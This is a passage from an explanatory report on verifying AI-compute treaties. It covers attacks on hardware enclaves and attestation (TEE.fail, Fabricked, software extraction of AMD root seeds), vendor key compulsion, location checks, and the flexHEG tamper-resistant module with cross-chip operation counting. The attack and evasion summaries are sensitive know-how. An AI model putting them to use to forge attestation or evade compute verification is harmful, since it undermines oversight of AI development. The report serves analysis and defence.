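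Firmware can fix only part of the problem, however. In its April 2026 paper, Intel still promises no protection against physical replay in either mode. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026, partly because Intel dropped the stronger encryption for speed and would face the same slowdown again. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that is both strong and scalable. Researchers have proposed designs, including *SecScale*, but it takes several years to get from a proposed design to processors deployed across a data center.

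Some new flaws require no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack presented at USENIX Security 2026 that succeeds 100% of the time. It gives a malicious host full access to the memory of a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors and lets the host forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* confirms that the flaw affects some Zen 5-based products and lists updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD generation.

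AMD treats Fabricked as a breach of its promises and is fixing it, which is how the commercial system should work. A prover could still exploit such a flaw before anyone else discovered it, but once an update exists, the verifier can refuse reports from machines that lack it. The verifier can't screen out TEE.fail this way, because fully updated machines are vulnerable too.

### Guards, cameras and proof of location

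The usual response to these attacks is to keep attackers away from the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a Google data center with armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would struggle to get in with a briefcase of equipment, even though the TEE.fail attack takes only about 15 minutes. The paper calls such an attack "loud" because several people have to obtain the equipment, bring it in, install it and collect the data, and any of them may leave a trace or talk.

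The blockchain industry provided an early test of this reply. Some networks had let anyone join with a server that produced a valid attestation report, so strangers owned the hardware and could make money by cheating. This arrangement resembles a treaty more than an ordinary cloud contract does. After the attacks of 2025, every network that published a response either already required more than a valid report to join or added such a requirement.

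An ordinary attestation report identifies the processor and the software but not the building the machine is in. According to Ritual, anyone can download the startup firmware Google publishes for its confidential machines and run it at home, and the resulting report will look like one from Google's cloud. Several projects try to supply the missing location information.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) pairs the enclave's report with a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Both reports contain measurements of the same startup process. The verifier compares them, and a mismatch shows that the reports came from different machines. This stops a dishonest operator from running the work on a server in a private laboratory while presenting location evidence from a server in a reputable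 data center.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use the second component. The organization that manages a server reads the unique identity number in the processor's signed documents and issues a certificate for that number. The verifier checks the enclave's report as usual, then checks that the certificate contains the same number. In Sakurai's tests, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds. The organization can withdraw the certificate immediately if it sells the server or suspects tampering. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

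Both systems protect against a stranger who pretends to be a trusted company, but not against the company itself. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider will not physically tamper with its own servers, because the damage to its reputation and revenue would outweigh any benefit. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. If the prover runs the data center, a valid certificate proves that the processor is held by the party the verifier suspects.

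The verifier could change who issues the certificates by having its inspectors visit the site, record each processor's identity and accept reports only from processors on their list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, already works somewhat like this. Several independent organizations send witnesses to confirm where a processor is, and a majority of members must approve each entry in a shared registry. Sakurai considers this costly but suited to participants who distrust each other, which makes it the closest commercial model for a treaty.

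Recording a site's processors would be laborious, but their number is limited. The server that Gu and colleagues tested had two main processors for eight GPUs, and at that ratio a site with 10,000 GPUs has 2,500 processors to record. However, the alliance's witnesses can confirm only where a processor was on the day of the visit. The alliance's charter also includes continuous monitoring, but the Ritual author reports that this part is not yet in operation.

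Without continuous monitoring, the prover could open a listed server after the inspectors left. It could also have opened the server before they arrived and kept what it found. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's attestation identity when the machine enters service, if the processor allows it. On Intel machines, a reset gives the platform a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. Inspectors could watch the reset and then start their list, but they would still have to rule out tampering from then on.

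Guards employed by the prover cannot do that. The argument that a physical attack is hard to hide assumes that someone in the building has a reason to object. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, has argued that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. In a government facility, the staff may have security clearances, believe in the operation and face prison for talking about it. A government can also silence a private company. The Ritual article cites more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. These letters do not order anyone to modify a server, so they are not evidence of tampering, but the secrecy they impose weakens Glaze's argument.

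The verifier would need its own cameras and guards, or joint ones, covering every server for as long as the treaty relied on it. If 15 minutes is enough for an attack, even a short gap in the recording would matter. Technicians in a large data center regularly open servers to replace faulty parts, including memory, so an inspector cannot treat every open case as a violation. Either the inspector watches each repair closely, or the technicians take the server to a room that both sides control. The prover may fear that foreign cameras will record secrets such as the layout of its network.

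Stronger memory encryption would help regardless of who employed the guards, because it would make the memory bus much less useful to an attacker. It would not stop someone from opening the chip or disturbing its power supply. A sealed casing around the server protects against more of these attacks, but adding one moves the design some way from commercial hardware.

### Deterrence instead of perfect protection

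Defenders of commercial enclaves also argue that, although a state can break the hardware, the hardware only has to make attacks risky enough to deter cheating. Under the covert-adversary condition, which Cankaya adopted from cryptography, a prover that must hide its cheating is deterred if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain.

Scale helps the verifier. Suppose a prover wants to run a forbidden model on 100 declared GPUs in servers of eight, and has to tamper with 13 servers to do it. If inspectors would discover the tampering on any one server with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they discover at least one of n servers is

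p = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose the chance of discovery per server, q, is only 5%. With a single server, the overall chance of discovery, p, is also 5%, so the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain to deter cheating. With 13 servers, p is about 49%, and a penalty a little over twice the gain is enough. With 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers, p is above 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a modest chance of discovery per server could deter a large operation and do little to deter a small one.

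The calculation depends on the prover having to attack each server separately, and the inspectors' list of processors helps to ensure this. According to Sakurai, the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the identity of its processor. A prover who extracted one key therefore could not use it to impersonate the other processors on the list, and a processor that reported far more work than it could do would attract attention. Without such a list, the prover might need only one successful attack, carried out in a private laboratory.

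Rehearsal, which Cankaya warns of, weakens the argument further, because anyone can buy commercial servers to practise on and the equipment for TEE.fail is cheap. A government could try the attack on hundreds of identical servers, have its own experts look for traces afterwards and proceed only when they found none. This would lower q and also make the results for different servers depend on each other, because if inspectors miss the method on the first server, they will probably miss it on the other 12. In the example, p could then stay close to 5% however many servers the prover opened.

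A forged report may not leave a trace either. It carries a valid signature, so ordinary checking software cannot tell it from a real one. In one demonstration of TEE.fail, a report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating. A careful verifier would reject those measurements because they would not match the approved software, but a forger could avoid this by copying the approved measurements. Chuang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator in a blockchain system could use the attack to make money without being detected. Memory modules are also made to be easily removed, so a server has no built-in record of what someone once plugged into its sockets. Ordinary servers do not, on their own, meet Ansari's standard that an attack on a state's own chips should leave evidence for later inspectors.

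The verifier can still draw on evidence from outside the enclave, such as power readings, staff interviews and reruns of sampled jobs. These checks set a minimum probability of detection that does not depend on the chip, so a prover who has defeated the attestation could still be caught. Commercial enclaves can be one source of evidence among several in such a system, but the more the deterrent comes from the other checks, the less the enclave adds.

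Repeated checks can protect the evidence in this way, but not secrets. The Ritual author observes that if several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but each additional operator that holds a secret could leak it. A government could copy a rival's test questions out of an enclave without forging anything, and might never give the rival a reason to investigate. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the verifier's own secrets, which is a reason to run secret tests in the neutral center that Harack and colleagues propose rather than in the prover's building.

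## Who controls the keys behind an attestation

Anyone with the right key can forge an attestation report on another computer, even in another country, and cameras watching the server it describes would show no tampering. A verifier who relies on signed reports therefore needs to know who could have copied the keys and who can certify new ones.

### From the factory to the verifier

AMD's server processors are a good example, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes their keys in detail. Each chip contains a 256-bit secret, the root seed, in a set of tiny fuses. When the processor starts, a program in read-only memory hashes the seed a number of times that depends on the firmware version. Versions run from 0 to 255, and

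value for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times.

The value for version 10 takes 245 rounds of hashing, and the value for version 11 takes 244. Someone who steals the version 10 value cannot run the hash backwards to get the version 11 value, so an update shuts the thief out. The processor repeats this procedure for three layers of updatable code and turns the result into the key that signs its reports. AMD's earlier chips kept one signing key for life, so no update could help if that key was stolen.

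The verifier then asks AMD's Key Distribution Service for a certificate for that chip and firmware version. The certificate is AMD's signed statement that a public key belongs to the chip. As with Nvidia's GPUs, the verifier follows a chain of signatures up to a root key, in this case AMD's.

These checks show only that someone used a private key that AMD had vouched for. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds such a key, or who can certify one, can in principle sign a report with any contents and without having the chip. A thief needs the secret from a real processor, but someone who controls AMD's certificate-signing key could create a new key on a laptop and issue a certificate for it under a made-up processor. Intel and Nvidia have the same power over the certificates for their own chips.

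AMD also lets cloud companies load customized keys into its processors and use them to sign attestation reports. A treaty verifier would probably have to refuse such reports, because the cloud company would be part of the prover.

### Extraction from the chip

AMD's versioned keys protect the verifier only while the root seed stays secret. In work that became public in May 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used only software to extract the seed from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Whoever has the seed can forge valid reports for any firmware version.

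As with TEE.fail, the verifier cannot solve the problem by requiring updated machines. The owner can also calculate the key for the updated version, and AMD's service will supply a real certificate for it. The owner does not have to open the server, so cameras would not help much either.

AMD told the researchers in April that it saw no need to act because the attack begins with a flaw that was already public. A commercial customer can perhaps accept that answer and move to newer processors, but a treaty verifier could not. The flaw is in read-only memory, and most of the researchers' proposed fixes would require changes to the chip, so the verifier would have to reject reports from that whole generation of processors or find other evidence about those machines. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips.

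The researchers tested only Milan, and newer EPYC generations may protect the seed better. A prover would also have to attack each chip separately, but running a program on a thousand servers is much easier than attaching probes to them.

### Compulsion by a government

AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American companies. If the United States were the prover, it could order one of them to certify a key for a processor that did not exist. Only a few employees would need to know, and the government could forbid them to talk. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors headquartered in the same country.

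No order of this kind to a chip vendor has become public, but the US government has tried to keep access to other people's keys before. In 1993 the National Security Agency introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted data but gave the government access through key escrow. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the project as a failure that created a central weakness and undermined users' confidence. Escrowing attestation keys would do a different kind of harm from escrowing encryption keys, because it would let a government fabricate evidence rather than read secrets.

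The risk from the vendor depends on where the chips are. If American chips run in an American data center, China has to worry that the attestation reports are false. If the same chips run in a Chinese data center, the United States has little reason to suspect the vendor of helping China. China would worry instead that the chips could leak secrets or be shut down from abroad.

### The H20 dispute and location checks

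China has already raised this worry in public. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia developed to comply with US export restrictions. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents, as Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks before the summons.

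A claim from unnamed experts is weak evidence of a backdoor. The summons does not prove much either, since Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The notices Chinese officials sent next are better evidence of distrust. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), they discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, which is the kind of work a treaty verifier would want to check. But China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so suspicion may not have been the only motive.

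The Chinese regulator had also complained that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later passed a version of their bill, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that shows whether someone has diverted them. On-site audits and electronic location checks would both count. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China.

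The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

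On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US agency that enforces export controls. The requirement is an open condition of doing business, not a kill switch. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably question the neutrality of a treaty report certified by a company that also helps enforce American export law.

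Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. A trusted server sends a message and times the reply:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals travel about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the sender is at most about 100 kilometers away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using a chip.

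Location checks depend on the same keys as attestation reports. The timing of a reply shows where it came from, but only the signature links it to a particular chip. An owner who had extracted the chip's key could answer from a small computer in the permitted city while running the chip somewhere else. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

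China could avoid American keys by using its own chips. Huawei sells server processors with enclaves. A Chinese company would then create and certify the keys, however, and American inspectors would have the same reasons to doubt its signatures that Chinese inspectors have to doubt Nvidia's. The two countries could in theory run their declared work on each other's chips, which would make the signatures more credible to the verifiers. But each country would then have to trust its rival's hardware with its secrets, and the H20 dispute suggests that China would refuse.

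### Slow revocation

A vendor that learns of a stolen key can revoke the certificate, but the verifier may not find out for months. AMD received a report of the flaw behind the Milan attack on January 6, 2026. It planned to let the researchers publish on February 24, then asked them to wait until May 12 because the flaw also affected a line of workstation processors. The total delay was 126 days, longer than the 100 hidden GPUs in Gloria Z's example would need to reach the strict training threshold.

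Such delays give vendors time to prepare updates before criminals learn of the flaw. Under a treaty, though, the verifier would spend those months relying on chips that the vendor knew to be vulnerable. If the treaty required vendors to warn inspectors from a rival state at once, that state's intelligence service would also learn of an unrepaired flaw in servers all over the world.

If nobody knows when the owner stole the key, revoking it still leaves every report since the last trustworthy inspection in doubt. To check those reports, the verifier would need other evidence about that period, such as power readings or recomputed samples of the work.

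Revocation can also be abused. A vendor's government could have a rival's certificates revoked without cause, making the rival's honest machines appear to fail inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that verification hardware can carry out. If revocation also required this approval, a cheating prover could keep its stolen keys valid by withholding consent. It would be safer to let the verifier stop accepting a key on its own authority, but require both sides' consent before anyone disables the machine.

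### Repairs for existing chips and new ones

The inspectors' list of processors could also reduce both sides' dependence on the vendor's certificates, without any change to the chips. If the list included each chip's public key and both governments signed it, the vendor could not add an invented processor. On AMD machines, the inspectors would have to renew the list after each firmware update, because the keys change with the firmware version. The list would not protect against an owner who had extracted a listed chip's secret or a manufacturer that had kept a copy.

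Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys and parties. This makes forgery harder only if no single government can compel all the signers. If a cheater has a 10% chance of corrupting any one signer, the chance of corrupting two independent signers is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If one government can compel both, the chance is still 10%. A server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU already produces reports from two companies, but both are American.

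The parties would also have to decide how many signatures a report needs. If it needs t of n possible signatures, a forger has to corrupt t signers, while n − t + 1 signers can block an honest report. If two rivals must both sign, either can stop the system by refusing. They could add a neutral signer and accept any two signatures out of three, but then the neutral party and one rival could forge a report together.

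An extra signature also adds little if the second device only signs the first one's report. To expose a false Nvidia report, the other side's device has to observe the work directly, for example by monitoring data that passes between chips. This requires new equipment, although Baker and colleagues think operators could retrofit some versions to existing chips.

Another proposal is to derive the key from the chip's physical irregularities, which differ even between chips from the same production line. A circuit called a physically unclonable function measures these irregularities, such as slight variations in signal speed, and turns them into a key. The manufacturer doesn't have to generate or install the key, so it has no factory copy to hand over to a government. Gloria Z regards this as the way to avoid trusting whoever supplied the key.

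The method removes only part of that trust. Someone still has to certify that the resulting public key belongs to a real chip, and a manufacturer could hide a circuit that leaks the private key. An owner might also extract the key while the chip is using it. The method also requires a new chip design, because a vendor cannot add the measuring circuit to chips it has already sold.

Joint supervision could deal with the certification problem. Both sides would watch a ceremony in which each fed a secret random number into the chip, and the chip would hash the two numbers together to make its key. Neither side could calculate the key from its own number alone. Both would then sign a certificate for the public half of the key, without needing the vendor's approval.

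Existing chips allow a weaker version. The two sides could inspect a server, start an agreed program in its enclave and have the program create a joint key. They would then accept only reports signed with that key, so a government that pressured the vendor afterwards could not simply certify a replacement. But during this setup, the sides would still depend on the vendor's attestation to show that the right program was running. They might also have to repeat the setup whenever the server restarted, and an owner who could read the enclave's memory could steal the new key as well.

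To make the joint key the chip's actual root of trust, designers would have to build a way to install it in the hardware. Both sides would also have to check that the circuit combined their numbers correctly and kept no copy. Baker and colleagues call for open-source designs, thoroughly vetted by experts, for chip security features, and for chipmakers to adopt them in leading AI chips.

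## How a purpose-built module would work

Publishing a chip's design would help both sides check how it makes and guards its keys, but the owner could still open the server. The flexHEG proposal, which came from David Dalrymple of ARIA, therefore adds physical protection. Dalrymple explained in *flexHEG* (2025) that the hardware should keep data secret, work correctly and stay available, without giving anyone a hidden channel for spying on the owner.

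The design has two main parts, a secure enclosure and a guarantee processor. The processor checks a chip's work, and the enclosure protects both the chip and the processor. Without the enclosure, the owner could rewire a server to bypass the processor. The two parts are separate so that different parties can develop and manufacture them.

### The secure enclosure

In the main version, a casing encloses one AI chip, its memory, the guarantee processor and the key that signs reports. In the servers that TEE.fail attacked, by contrast, the signing keys passed through memory modules in open sockets.

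The casing could also surround a tray of chips, a rack or even the whole data center. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop because they need not fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who gets into a large enclosure reaches many chips at once.

The usual way to detect entry is to embed a winding conductor or a fine mesh in the wall. A circuit inside constantly measures its resistance or capacitance, and a drill that cuts or disturbs the conductor changes the reading. Another method sends radio waves around the inside of the casing and detects changes in how they reflect. When Petrie and colleagues wrote, researchers had tested a prototype of the radio method only with metal probes.

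An attacker may also try to disturb the electronics without piercing the enclosure, so it needs sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Each sensor can trigger the alarm on its own, so disabling one does not stop the others from triggering it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the module is unplugged, and if the battery fails too, the module responds as if someone had broken in.

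The enclosure would not need a battery if the mesh in its wall served as a physically unclonable function, with the module deriving its key from the mesh's electrical irregularities. Drilling through the mesh would change these irregularities, and the module could no longer produce the key. However, measuring the mesh may take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. An attacker might also read the key from the wires that carry it inside the module when the processor uses it. The flexHEG designers suggest arranging these wires so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

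How a module should respond to an alarm depends on its purpose. To protect secrets, it must erase its data and keys. To protect the evidence, it must also alert the verifier. For example, it could send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors could investigate any module whose signal stops. If the module also enforces rules, it must disable the AI chip before the attacker can free the chip from the guarantee processor.

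The designers describe several ways to destroy a chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, which would not require a new chip design. Manufacturers could instead scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the circuits. An antifuse is a tiny gap that a high voltage permanently closes, and closing them would disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues note that someone still has to check whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair the antifuses. A third idea is to put nanothermite, which burns very hot, on the chip, but this complicates manufacturing and could be dangerous if badly designed.

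### Heat, cables and repairs

Companies have sold sealed security modules for decades, but those modules produce far less heat than AI chips. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. If the wall of the enclosure lies between the chip and its cooler, all that heat must pass through it:

temperature difference = heat per unit of area × wall thickness ÷ thermal conductivity.

Petrie and colleagues work this out for a chip of 820 square millimeters that gives off 700 watts through 2 centimeters of copper:

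(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 42.6 °C.

If the wall were solid copper and its outside were at 20 °C, the chip would run at a little under 63 °C. A real wall would also need sensing layers, which may conduct heat less well. A wall in this position therefore has to be thin.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and use air or liquid to carry the heat out. Air could flow through metal foam, which has no straight path for a probe, while radio sensors check that nobody has reshaped the foam. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Petrie and colleagues think an enclosure can probably handle the heat, but each design needs its own heat calculation.

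Cables are another weak point, because anyone can tap them once they leave the casing. The module therefore has to encrypt the data, which takes about 75 operations per byte by the designers' estimate. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so

share of the chip's capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

For the NVLink connections between GPUs, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, this comes to 3.4%. For the slower connection to the rest of the server, it is about 0.5%. Traffic between the chip and its memory would take 11%, a good reason to keep the memory inside the casing. In practice, dedicated circuits would do the encryption. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues considered the overhead of encrypting the connections between chips the main open question about this component, and Nvidia has since built NVLink encryption into products it sells.

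Repairs are harder to plan for, because technicians can't keep opening a casing meant to stay shut. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. The more chips an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one will fail. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a figure invented for illustration, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure that year. The manufacturer could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. This is easier in a rack where all the chips connect through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

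If each enclosure holds one chip, technicians can replace the whole module when it fails. But a prover could report working modules as broken and keep them to practise attacks on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sending failed modules to a trusted facility for destruction.

False alarms may be the most expensive problem. AI chips heat up and cool down as their workload changes, which can shift the sensor readings. If each module raised a false alarm once in 1,000 years of operation, a site with 100,000 modules would have 100 false alarms a year. That might be acceptable if an alarm only erased keys, but much less so if it destroyed the chip. Less sensitive sensors would reduce these losses but make tampering harder to detect. Petrie and colleagues include a tolerable false-alarm rate among their design goals but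 do not specify the rate.

An enclosure that only reveals tampering avoids many of these problems. It probably needs no battery or means of destroying the chip, and it could use the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors already use. Researchers have defeated some of those seals, but doing so undetected on a large share of a data center's chips would be much harder. The method works only if inspectors can visit and a violation lasting until their visit would be tolerable.

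### The record of certified security modules

The closest existing products are hardware security modules, small sealed computers that store cryptographic keys and perform calculations with them. The US standard FIPS 140-3 rates such modules on four levels. At the highest, Level 4, the casing must detect and respond to an intrusion. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with this rating, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, but they did it by exploiting its software rather than breaching its casing.

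This record is better than that of commercial enclaves, but it is hard to interpret. The manufacturers publish little about their defenses, so fewer outsiders can test them, and an intelligence agency that had broken into a module would have no reason to announce it. Certification shows that a module passed a defined set of tests, but those tests do not establish how it would hold up against a government that bought a hundred copies and spent years attacking them.

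In 2024 the flexHEG designers, Petrie and colleagues, thought it unclear whether a state could break the best enclosures. By 2025 the designers thought a state probably could, although they could not estimate the cost per device. A high cost per device would hinder a secret training run on thousands of chips much more than the theft of one model.

The certificate also does not carry over to an AI chip, which produces more heat and has more connections than the certified devices. Petrie and colleagues suggest adapting the certification process to flexHEG modules. Their project had begun a prototype with off-the-shelf parts and openly published hardware and software. The parts cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team wanted to give other researchers something to build on and did not expect the prototype to meet all the security requirements.

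### What the guarantee processor can observe

The designers prefer to put the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take to the AI chip. They call a component in this position an interlock. The owner cannot start a job without sending it through the interlock, which can also hold back data to stop a job that breaks the rules.

The interlock can read the traffic between chips and, with the right connection, the contents of the AI chip's memory. It can also collect the instructions sent to the chip, the chip's performance counters and its power use. A verifier may not want to rely on the counters, because the AI chip's design is secret and complicated. Using the traffic and the guarantee processor's own clock does not require trusting that design, so an interlock can treat the AI chip largely as a black box. This would make the interlock easier to use with chips from different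 companies.

Petrie and colleagues favor a separate chip because outsiders can examine it more easily than a small area of a closed commercial design. Its design could build on open projects such as Caliptra, which the industry consortium CHIPS Alliance manages for use in data-center processors, GPUs and network cards. Rival states might still not trust such a chip.

Using two chips creates a weakness between them. Someone could intercept AI chips in the supply chain before they are joined to their guarantee processors and use them without restrictions. To prevent this, the manufacturer could pair the chips cryptographically, so that neither works without the other. An attacker might also insert a device into the wiring between them. Servers with a separate TPM already face this problem, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026)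 describes a technique for protecting that connection.

### Checking a claim about a workload

Individual AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers, whether they are training a forbidden model or serving an approved one. The guarantee processors can only tell the two apart by determining how the calculations relate to each other.

In the approach the designers find most promising, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens: which block of memory it read, what it calculated and where it put the result. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample of the calculations. The designers would like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it could recheck a random 1 in 192 operations, a prover who falsified 1,000 of them would escape notice with probability

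(191 ÷ 192)^1,000 ≈ 0.5%.

This assumes the guarantee processor gets a true copy of the data. If the AI chip can send it false memory contents, a correct recalculation proves little about what the chip actually computed.

Other approaches require less of the hardware. The module could keep detailed logs for human auditors, but the auditors would see the prover's secrets. A program could estimate the type of work from power use and traffic, but it might raise false alarms, and a prover who knew how it worked could adjust a forbidden job until it passed. A third option is to require developers to use approved programming tools that leave out forbidden operations, which would simplify checking but make research less convenient.

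The designers assume that each chip starts about 10 tasks a second and that each task takes a kilobyte to describe. With 100,000 chips working together, a full record of operations would grow by about a gigabyte every second, too fast for each module to keep its own copy. The guarantee processors therefore have to summarize the record as they go, and the designers have worked out in some detail how to do this for a limit on training operations.

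### Counting operations across many chips

Suppose a company declares that 80% of its data center serves customers and 20% trains a new model, when the whole site is working on one training run. Or suppose it declares ten small runs that are really stages of a large one. To detect either lie, the verifier needs to know how much computing could have contributed to the finished model, wherever in the data center it took place.

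At the start, the operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets the count to zero. From then on, the interlock keeps a table of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each had performed. It attaches this table to any data it sends. The receiving interlock compares the two tables and, for each chip, keeps the larger number:

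new count for chip s = max(own count for s, received count for s).

The total behind a result is the sum of all the counts in the table.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000. A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With tables that list each chip's operations separately, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000.

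Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a table for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. Chips in a training run exchange gigabytes, so the extra traffic would be small. A chip may keep calculating while it sends a long result, so the interlock adds an allowance for this work to the table in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds the allowance.

The count can be used to enforce a limit or just to provide evidence. An interlock would enforce the limit by blocking any step that would take the total over the threshold. For evidence alone, the modules could sign a statement that training the model with a given hash took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the training.

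The obvious way to cheat is to take a half-trained model out of the system and bring it back as "training data" with its operation count reset to zero. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of all incoming data, and an auditor must then confirm that the data behind the hash is what the developer says it is. Alternatively, the rules could require the hash to have been on record for, say, three months before the data can enter. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, and the nine waits between them would take 27 months.

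The method still has gaps. It depends on an accurate count from each chip, which may have to come from the chip's own counters or an estimate based on power use. It also misses work that a chip discards before sending anything, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train several specialist networks separately, each below the limit, and then direct each question to the right one. They expect this to perform worse than a single large network, and suggest lowering the limits to compensate.

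No count can reveal what people do with a model's answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Cankaya's hardest case, the use of an approved model for forbidden work, would therefore remain hard even with a flexHEG module in every server.

### Changing the rules

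A treaty's rules will need revision as AI develops, so the guarantee processor has to accept new software. Before installing an update, it computes the update's hash and counts how many different authorized parties have signed it. If the update has fewer valid signatures than the treaty requires, the old rules stay in force. The treaty could require more signatures for a new program than for a small change to a numerical limit.

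A prover might not install new rules it dislikes. If the modules only produce evidence, this hardly matters, because each report identifies the rules it was checked against. If they also enforce the rules, the software needs an expiry date. Petrie and colleagues suggest about three months, after which the module blocks the chip until the owner installs a valid version. The owner can compile the update from public source code and carry it into the building by hand, so the data center needs no outside connection.

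Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, every member of a small group of major states would have to sign a new set of rules, but a majority could extend the existing set. No single state could then impose rules on the others or shut everything down by refusing to sign. The drawback is that the state least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be.

As a further safeguard, the modules could always accept a fixed minimum set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. An owner who considered new rules abusive could go back to the minimum set. But if someone later found a security flaw in that set, nobody could force owners to replace it.

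### From existing enclaves to new chips

The designers compare several ways to run the same checks, including some that use hardware data centers already have, and they do not insist on the complete module.

| Where the checks run | Main security weakness | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software in commercial enclaves | Physical attacks; the owner can also run other software | Shortest |
| The GPU's own security processors | Closed design that the manufacturer controls | Short, if the manufacturer cooperates |
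| A replacement server-management module | Off the main data path, so easier to deceive | Moderate |
| A replacement network card | Does not carry the traffic between GPUs in the same rack | Moderate, if data-center operators cooperate |
| A guarantee processor built into the AI chip or its memory | The hardest to bypass, but harder for outsiders to inspect | Longest, because it needs new chips |

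With commercial enclaves, a program on the main processor signs a record of the code and data that a job used. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have worked on such systems. The designers also have doubts about enclaves in a hostile owner's hands, but think enclaves could provide some verification while engineers develop better hardware. They would support this verification with tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies' work.

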